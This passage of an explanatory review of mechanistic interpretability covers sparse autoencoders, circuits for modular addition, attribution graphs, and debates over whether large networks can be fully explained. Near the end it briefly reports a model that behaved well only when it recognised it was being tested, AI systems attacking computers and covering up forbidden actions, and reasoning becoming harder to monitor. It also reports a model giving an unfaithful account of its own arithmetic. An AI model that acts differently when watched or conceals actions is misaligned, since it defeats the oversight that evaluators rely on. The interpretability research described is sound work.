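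Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at once. This is normal in text, where hardly any sentence is about both tennis and Portuguese tax law. In a larger layer, with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically produce a false reading of only about 0.03, so its 1,000 units can hold far more than 1,000 features. But the activity of a single unit reflects a mixture of features, as in the small example, where all three affect the first unit.

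Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on recordings of the first network's activity. It describes each recorded activity $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length 1, each with a strength $a_i$ that is zero or positive. Training adjusts the directions and strengths to reduce

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

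The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, feature B produces the activity (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has found B's direction can describe this activity with a total strength of 1. One that has only the directions left, right, up and down needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the directions that the network itself uses.

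These directions come without labels, so researchers write one for each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's team found interpretable features this way in a one-layer language model in 2023, and in Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, in 2024. Sparse autoencoders have known failures, such as finding different features when retrained, but researchers now use features from a closely related method to trace circuits in language models.

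### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues chose the task of addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, the ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The team trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

The network was a transformer, the type used in today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and layers of ordinary units then process it at each token. This transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 units. It received the two numbers and an equals sign, and produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after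 4.

The trained network adds by turning numbers into angles. On a clock with only five hours, the method is short enough to do by hand. The sum 3 + 4 should give 2. Each hour is 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The cosine and sine of an angle are the coordinates of a point on a circle, which gives (−0.809, −0.588) for 3 and (0.309, −0.951) for 4. Two standard identities then produce the coordinates of the combined angle:

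$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = -0.250 - 0.559 = -0.809$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = -0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588$$

(The last digit is slightly off because of rounding.) This is the point at 144 degrees, the position of 2. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144, so wrapping around the circle leaves the remainder. The network then scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between the candidate's position and this point. The candidates 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2.

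With 113 hours, one hour is only 3.2 degrees, and the right answer would beat its neighbours by just 1 to 0.998. The trained network avoids such close results by using five circles at once. On each circle, every number moves $k$ times as far around as it would on the ordinary clock, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If all the circles count equally, the score of a candidate $c$ for the sum $a + b$ is

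$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

On the circle with $k = 14$, a candidate that is wrong by 1 scores 0.71. One that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost a full turn. But this candidate scores poorly on two of the other circles, so its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

A specific part of the network carries out each step. The embedding, the first set of weights, holds the sines and cosines for each number. The attention heads and the 512 units compute the products in the two identities. Attention can multiply because it scales the information it copies by a factor that depends on the input. The final weights hold the sine and cosine of each candidate's angle, so the last step only multiplies by constants and adds.

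### Evidence for the circle algorithm

If this account is right, the weights should contain waves of particular frequencies, one for each value of $k$. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six are substantial in the embedding, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five. A sine and a cosine for each of these five, ten patterns in all, reproduce the weights from the units to the answers with an error below 0.55%. When Nanda and colleagues combined the activity of the units along the ten corresponding directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the results.

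Such patterns could exist without contributing to the network's answers, so the team also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly leftover noise. When the team deleted the ten directions from the activity of the units, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

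The account is less exact for individual units. For 433 of the 512 units, a short formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in their activity. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, but this left the other 79 units unchanged. "Fully" is therefore a slight overstatement, although there is strong evidence that the network relies on this algorithm. The results were broadly the same for networks with different depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data.

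### What the algorithm reveals about grokking

This network fitted its training pairs early on, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through them. Alethea Power and colleagues had described this pattern, called grokking, in 2022. Judged by accuracy alone, it looks like a sudden discovery.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the circle method works alone by removing everything except the five frequencies from the network's output. They also removed just those five frequencies to measure how well the network does on its training pairs without it.

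For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and didn't use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers on the training pairs depended more and more on those frequencies, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and test accuracy jumped. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers had hampered the general algorithm. So the network built the algorithm gradually, long before test accuracy rose.

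Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, appears to drive this change. The circle method fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the penalty favours it. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the networks never grokked, and with weaker regularisation they took much longer. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes the network as a mixture of a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that only these two kinds of circuit matter for the loss on this task.

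The algorithm directly explains why the network succeeds on new pairs. Each number appears in roughly 68 training pairs, apparently enough for training to place it on the circles. Once the numbers are in place, the identities for adding angles hold for every pair, including the about 8,900 left out of training.

The case also supports the view that the training process matters, because many other weight settings would have fitted the same pairs. But the explanation depends on a penalty that the team added to training, and they could not predict when the jump would happen. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work, even though a single circuit solves the task.

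### Modular arithmetic in an image generator

A similar algorithm has turned up in a very different kind of network. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The handwritten letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to generate a picture of the letter for their sum modulo 23. For example, W and C stand for 22 and 2, which add up to 24, or 1 modulo 23, so the correct picture is a B.

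The team trained the model on 90% of the pairs and kept both orders of each pair either in training or in the test, so the model couldn't pass the test by swapping the letters of a pair it had already seen. When each letter had one fixed picture, the model grokked and eventually got nearly 100% of the new pairs right.

Kim and colleagues found that the model arranged the letters in a circle. The attention stage contained sines and cosines of each number at four main frequencies. The next stage mostly replaced these with products of a sine or cosine of one number and a sine or cosine of the other. Along the directions linked to the correct output picture, the products had the signs and pairings required by the trigonometric identities for adding angles.

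When each letter had 256 different pictures, the model first worked out the sum and then refined the drawing. To find when it switched from one to the other, the team put a wrong letter in the answer's place and added different amounts of noise. The model could correct the letter only when the noise was above a certain level. This threshold closely matched the point at which the frequencies inside the model rapidly became less concentrated.

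Kim and colleagues knew from the earlier work which algorithm to look for, so their study is a weaker test than discovering it from scratch would have been. Still, their network used the same trigonometry even though it had to draw its answers rather than choose them from a list. Zhong and colleagues, however, have found transformers that solve modular addition in another way. Kim and colleagues leave open whether such mechanisms exist in diffusion models trained on other tasks.

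### Induction heads

Some parts of language models perform simple operations that people can state, even though the models have no single task with a known mathematical structure. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mr Quill" and later reaches "Mr" again. An earlier attention head has already recorded, at each word, which word came before it, so "Quill" is marked as following "Mr". At the second "Mr", the induction head uses this record to give most of its attention to "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

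This procedure works for a name that never appeared in training, because it depends on the repetition rather than the name. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers examined the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict what comes next. That hypothesis is much broader than the claim that the heads copy repeated patterns.

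### Replacement models and attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a language model's units with features that are easier to label so that they can trace longer chains of steps. They train a component called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output that the layers of units send to the rest of the model. As in a sparse autoencoder, a penalty keeps most of the transcoder's features inactive at any moment. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features. The model with the transcoder in place of its units is called the replacement model.

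The replacement model is only an approximation. For a smaller, 18-layer language model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest cases. The team therefore corrects it separately for each prompt they study. They add an unexplained error term for the part of the original's activity that the features miss, and they copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may not compute it by the same steps.

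With the attention patterns fixed, each feature adds to later features in proportion to its own strength, so the team can calculate how much each one contributed to later features. An attribution graph shows the active features as points and these contributions as arrows. Because a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, a program removes the least influential parts. This leaves about a tenth of the points, with a 20% drop in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

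The graph describes the replacement model, so anything inferred from it about the original model is a hypothesis. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested one such hypothesis in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, the model produced "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the whole sentence would not respond this way, but the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

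### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". At the equals sign, some features represent the exact numbers, others their last digits, and others their rough size.

One path works out the last digit of 36 + 59. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. On the roughest path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. Combining the results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

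The last-digit path is addition modulo 10, but the graph contains a memorised table instead of rotations on a circle. Ameisen and colleagues say the table entries are needed because units and transcoder features add up their inputs and become active if the total is high enough. A single feature that works this way can't recognise every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its input totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four inputs. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which equal 4 and 6. Intermediate features for particular combinations solve this problem.

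Interventions on the original model mostly agreed with the graph. When the team reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened but the size estimate remained, and the model answered 98. Keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9 for the last digit gives the same answer. The same reasoning predicts 92 after reversing "ends in 9", but the model answered 91, so the explanation does not capture every detail.

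When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had arrived at 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to this procedure. The model's actual method combines a small table with estimates. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, a separate process from learning to add. A model's own account is therefore not a reliable way to find its algorithm.

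The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one text, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where predicting the next entry required adding about 39 minutes to a starting time that ended in 6. This reuse helps explain how a model can do arithmetic in such different settings. It remains unclear how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

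### How much the method recovers

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also leave out why attention moves information from one token to another, though in July 2025 Anthropic's team published a method for adding this. The replacement model used to build the graphs may also reach the same output as the original through different steps. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model that computes its result in a chain of several steps, which a transcoder replaced with separate single steps that gave the same result.

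Other groups have since built their own versions of the method, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list tools for several open language models, including Gemma and Qwen. Anthropic's more recent work has concentrated on making features more informative. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both respond to "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other did not change the answer. The second feature mainly feeds into features for the numerical codes computers use for colours. When the team suppressed it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

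Goel and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that mattered in each of ten groups of look-alike features. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts that activate each feature most, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. When it also saw which words each feature promotes and which later features it feeds into, its score improved to 0.355. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, but the result is a reason not to trust a label based only on what activates a feature.

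Long conversations pose a different problem, because an ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a separate list of features for every token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead trained one on the average activity over a whole message. In one conversation, an assistant wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature represented wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the averaged features to be the better description of a message 77% of the time. The ordinary features were better for telling one message from another, with 95% accuracy against 74%.

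Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. Like the averaged features, these translations can show what a model is representing, but they don't give the steps from input to answer the way the account of modular addition does.

Many researchers now have goals other than recovering whole algorithms. Barez and colleagues list the search for complete understanding as one of six research orientations, alongside practical safety work and the study of how models develop during training. They also propose common standards for judging whether a claimed mechanism is real. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but has shifted substantially over the past year towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is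 that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so the team wants to monitor their internal activity now. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) describe a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering at Google DeepMind.

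## The view that a complete account of a large network is out of reach

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both turned away from explaining whole networks, but that doesn't show the goal is impossible. Sceptics make three claims that people often confuse. Some hold that a large network has no short description. Others think that it may have one, but that nobody can find it with reasonable effort. Still others say only that researchers have better uses for their time. Evidence for one claim may offer little support for the others. A team that searches for two years without success has shown that a short description is hard to find, but one may still exist.

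### Tasks that may have no short rule

If no short rule can tell a cat from a dog, a network that does it well cannot be following one. Written rules for the task soon run into exceptions. Cats have pointed ears, but so do German shepherds, and the ears of a Scottish Fold cat lie flat. Cats have short muzzles, but so do pugs. Each exception needs another clause, and the clauses have to refer to pixel values, which change whenever the animal turns its head. Programmers spent decades writing such rules by hand and never came close to the accuracy of trained networks.

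Language models also have to store facts. No general principle implies that Austin is the capital of Texas or that the first volume of *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so a complete account of a model that uses these facts has to list them. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp.

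The argument is convincing for facts but weaker for procedures. A telephone directory has thousands of entries, yet anyone can learn to use it in a minute. A network might likewise store an enormous number of facts and use fairly short procedures to look them up. The rule that an induction head follows can be stated in one sentence. The programmers didn't find a short rule for recognising cats, but one may still exist.

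### Size, nonlinearity and the missing designer

Philosophers have looked for the source of the opacity in the networks themselves. Kathleen Creel calls a model algorithmically transparent if people can establish which high-level rules turn its inputs into outputs. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, reads Creel as saying that deep networks fail this test because the algorithm develops on its own during training.

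John Zerilli distinguishes between understanding a model's parts and understanding the whole model at once. A person can read the questions in each tree of a random forest but can't keep hundreds of trees in mind together. Nonlinearity is another obstacle. In a linear model, raising an input by 1 always changes the output by the same amount. In a network whose units output zero when their total input is negative, the same change may affect the output a lot or not at all, depending on the other inputs.

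The network that learned addition modulo 113 is a counterexample to the stronger versions of these arguments. Nobody designed its algorithm, and its 512 units were nonlinear, but Nanda and colleagues still recovered its method of adding angles. Nobody designed the heart either, and William Harvey worked out that it pumps blood around the body. Without a designer, the work is harder because there is no plan to consult. Size is the more serious obstacle, but it is a matter of degree, so it better supports the claim that a complete account would take a lot of work than the claim that there is none to find.

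Stein and Raidl suspect that training is irreducibly opaque, but that opacity would not extend to the trained network. Even if nobody can predict what network training will produce, the finished network stays fixed while people study it.

### Short codes that nobody can read

The compressed network behind the 16.6% guarantee for CIFAR-10 shows that a function can sort small photographs moderately well and still have a very short description. This is evidence that good performance does not always require a long description, but the best networks make far fewer mistakes and may need much longer descriptions.

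A short code isn't necessarily readable, though, because a computer still has to expand it into a full set of weights and run the network. The same problem arises with a simple arithmetic rule that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating the rule from 27 produces a sequence that climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The rule fits in a sentence, but neither of those numbers is apparent until someone carries it out.

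A long description can still be readable. A country's laws fill many shelves, but a lawyer can find the provision that applies to a case and explain it. The length of a network's description is therefore a poor test of whether people can understand the network. They need a description whose parts mean something and combine in ways they can follow, even if no one person reads all of it.

### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

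Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to find a network's parts. They describe its activity at any moment as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a long list. If those features belonged to the network itself, autoencoders trained separately on the same network should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, had only about 30% of their features in common. Several lists may describe the same activity usefully, just as people can divide a city into postal districts or school districts, but then there would be no grounds for calling any one list the network's own features.

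Barez and colleagues list several other failures. Some features never become active, and others are near-duplicates. Features also split. A small autoencoder may have one feature for mathematics while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry, and nothing indicates which size is right.

Absorption is a subtler problem, and it follows from the penalty on total strength. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{s}$ and the word "short" by a direction $\mathbf{t}$, both of length 1 and at right angles. When it reads "short", its activity is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$. Two separate features describe this with a total strength of 2. A single feature for the combined direction needs less:

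$$\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Training therefore favours the combined feature for this word, and the "starts with S" feature stays inactive. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in real language models. A researcher who reads the texts that activate the feature would see only words beginning with S and could reasonably label it "starts with S", but the label would be wrong for an unknown set of words.

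Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a language model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. The estimate is an extrapolation from scaling laws, but OpenAI similarly reported in 2024 that GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature autoencoder in place, performed like a model trained with about a tenth of its computation. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders in several layers, which may do further damage.

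Such losses can be more serious than they look. Take an imaginary model with a loss of 2.2 nats per token, of which more training could remove 0.5, and suppose that ten times as much computation cuts this removable part by 30%. If an autoencoder raises the loss to 2.41, the increase is only about 10%, but it undoes the benefit of a tenfold increase in computation. A common measure at the time made the damage look even smaller by comparing it with the effect of setting the layer's activity to zero. If that raises the loss to 10, the autoencoder has "recovered" 97% of the difference. In the discussion of Bushnaq's estimate, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but thought the conversion into computation was difficult to do well. Nanda guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

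Autoencoders gave mostly disappointing results on practical tasks. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them in probes, simple classifiers that read a property of the input from a model's internal activity. They expected probes that used a few interpretable features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of input, but for the most part they didn't. Attempts to make models forget particular knowledge had similarly poor results. The team still finds autoencoders useful for exploration, but regrets having spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores without knowing what score would be good enough.

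All this is strong evidence against one method, sparse autoencoders. Because they were the field's leading tool, it also supports the claim about the resources a complete account would require, but it doesn't show that networks lack readable parts.

### The part that circuits leave unexplained

Researchers can also explain one behaviour at a time. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 for the smallest GPT-2, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that detects the repeated name and copies the other one. When they disabled the model's other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

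The missing 13% is hard to interpret because the score depends on how researchers disable the other heads. They can set the heads' activity to zero or replace it with an average or with activity from another sentence, and Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that such choices can change the score considerably. Even an account that explains 99% of a model's average performance might completely miss the cause of misbehavior that occurs on one prompt in a thousand.

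This was one behaviour in a very small language model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude in *Unboxing the Black Box* that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. A typical study locates a feature, finds a circuit or separates features that share a unit. Nobody has shown how to combine thousands of such findings into one account of a large model.

### Whether the units are readable after all

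In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire attributes some of the trouble to a wrong assumption. Researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed that superposition had tangled unrelated features in the same units. Cammarata helped introduce the idea of superposition, but now thinks researchers misread the early evidence. Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, seemed to make sense. After Cammarata retrained the network with more modern architectural features, but the same size and data, 99–100% of those units were easy to interpret.

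From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of unit "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a unit's activity) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated are linked by the unit's history. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

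The essay attracted a lot of attention in October 2026, and several researchers were unconvinced. Newsroom America (2026) reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

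Hilton's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it and Cammarata's could both be right. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these units. A label such as "the Titanic" describes when a unit becomes active, but not what later layers do with the information. The units also form more than a trillion pairs, and Cammarata leaves open how much combinations matter.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, describes another result from Goodfire that makes the problem look more manageable. In a type of model that sends each token through only some of its units, researchers removed the weakest 92% of the units' activity, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. A reader might therefore need to consider only a small share of the units for any one token. But 2.9% is not trivial. In the imaginary model above, it would undo the benefit of doubling the computation.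 The same post recalls that the original purpose of mechanistic interpretability included anticipating how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, and labels that come from familiar text may not be enough for that.

### The pragmatic turn

The claim that a complete account isn't worth the effort became prominent in 2025. In July, the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda and summarised his message as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December, Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, set out what their team would do instead. They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach", though they couldn't rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

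Their alternative is to choose an important safety problem and measure progress on a proxy task, which is a smaller task with a clear result that any solution to the real problem would have to achieve. In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented being in a test and subtracted it. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% isn't necessarily the true rate, but the researchers showed that the original result was misleading without having to explain the rest of the network.

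Duede describes a similar case in mathematics. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that a link probably existed. The mathematicians then found that three of the measurements affected the network's answer most. They used these to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and eventually proved a theorem. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so they didn't need to understand the algorithm it had learned.

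In a statement on December 3, 2026, Lindsey raised a worry about reasoning that Claude doesn't write down. The worry extends to other models, since OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they need an answer soon.

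These are good reasons for changing priorities, but they concern urgency and don't show that a complete account is out of reach. A team that expected to have one in twenty years would make the same choice if it expected serious trouble in two.

### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that the field was making steady progress towards simpler circuits that match what networks compute, and that full understanding remained a reasonable goal. Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind post, objected to choosing research by its expected practical benefit. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and Ngo thinks a demand for results within ten years would have steered them away from their best work. Another commenter answered that the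 vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

A more specific weakness of proxy tasks is that researchers must already suspect a problem to look for it. Anthropic's researchers could look for a direction representing tests because they already suspected that the model recognised them. A complete account might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. That would be a great advantage, but no large model has such an account yet, whereas the pragmatic researchers have already helped to correct an actual test.

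### Networks trained to be readable

If ordinary networks are too tangled, engineers could train different ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, so there are fewer steps to trace.

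One model had to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In an early layer, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's output to the end of the string. A programmer could have written this algorithm, and removing these components from the model damaged its performance on the task. Across a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

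The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their new networks show that a readable method for matching quotation marks exists and can be learned, which counts against the claim that learned algorithms are unreadable by nature. However, an ordinary model may match quotation marks in another way. Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to existing ones so that the sparse models could explain them, but the results were preliminary.

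### AI agents as reverse engineers

AI models may be able to do the work of explaining large networks in place of people. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the units of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages in which a unit was active and wrote an explanation. It then used only this explanation to predict the unit's activity in other passages, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activity. According to Cammarata, only about 1.7% of the units counted as interpretable on the most generous measure. He now wants AI agents to run very large numbers of experiments on units and circuits.

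Even at ten cents a pole, labelling all of Qwen3-32B would cost about $330,000, a small sum for a large AI company, so cost would no longer be the main obstacle. Reliability is a bigger worry, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both made serious mistakes when given only a trained network's weights. An agent that can run the network can test its account by predicting what will change when it alters particular units, and people can check a sample of those predictions. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for such automated work and ways to combine it with human analysis.

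Even a correct account of a large model might contain millions of entries. People would probably need another language model to search it, and would have to decide how far to trust that model's answers.

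## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalization

Many functions usually fit the training examples equally well, and success on new inputs depends on which of them training produces. For example, suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and answer 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit that example, including (1, 2) and (5, 0). But on the new input (1, 0), the first pair of weights gives 1 and the second gives 5.

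Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at (1, 2). Each step changes the two weights in proportion to the two inputs, so the weights move in a straight line from zero until they fit. Of all the pairs that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest norm, or distance from zero, because the others lie on a line through it at right angles to the path. Its norm is about 2.2, compared with 5 for (5, 0). Zhang and colleagues pointed out in their paper on random labels that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm solution in any linear model with enough weights to fit every example. The solution depends on the starting point, and the same steps from (4, −2) lead to (5, 0).

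The output of a linear function with small weights changes gradually as the input changes, and many theorists call such functions simple. They argue that deep networks also favour simple functions among those that fit the training data equally well, and that this is why the networks generalize. Proponents disagree about whether the preference comes from the architecture or from gradient descent. Critics doubt that calling it a preference for simplicity explains anything.

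### Random networks favour simple functions

Some of the preference for simple functions exists before training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes work by Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Ard Louis and colleagues on which functions a network computes when its weights are random. Some functions were many orders of magnitude more likely than others, and the likely ones tended to have short descriptions.

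A counting argument suggests why. Suppose a network has a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and computes a certain function whenever 1,000 of those weights have the right values, whatever the rest are. Random weights produce that function with probability $2^{-1000}$. A function that needs 1,100 right values is $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times less likely. Functions that depend on fewer weights are therefore far more likely to appear, and they also have shorter descriptions, because a description only has to specify the weights that matter.

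A preference for simple functions can be enough for generalization, at least in theory. Suppose a program draws random weights until it finds some that fit all 50,000 training examples, and each draw has probability $2^{-1000}$ of producing the true rule. The program will need at most about $2^{1000}$ draws, so in effect it chooses from a class of that size. The bound for finite classes then caps its true error at about 1.4%, the same as the Occam bound gives for a function with a 1,000-bit description. Although no computer could make that many draws, the program would generalize without ever searching for a simple function.

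Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Louis and Joar Skalse argued in 2021 that real training resembles this program. On their view, gradient descent finds each function about as often as it appears among the random draws that fit the training data. The argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues made random networks behave chaotically, which weakened the preference for simple functions, and the networks generalized worse.

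### Drawing weights until they fit

In small-scale experiments reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested a method they called guess-and-check. They drew weights at random until a network labelled every training example correctly. With few training examples, networks found this way or by another method that used no gradients did about as well on new inputs as networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed that most of the weight settings that fit the training examples also do well on new inputs, an idea others now call the volume hypothesis. If so, gradient descent needs no bias toward good functions, because nearly all the weight settings where it could stop produce them. Wilson cites the experiment as evidence that the biases of the training method are not necessary for generalization.

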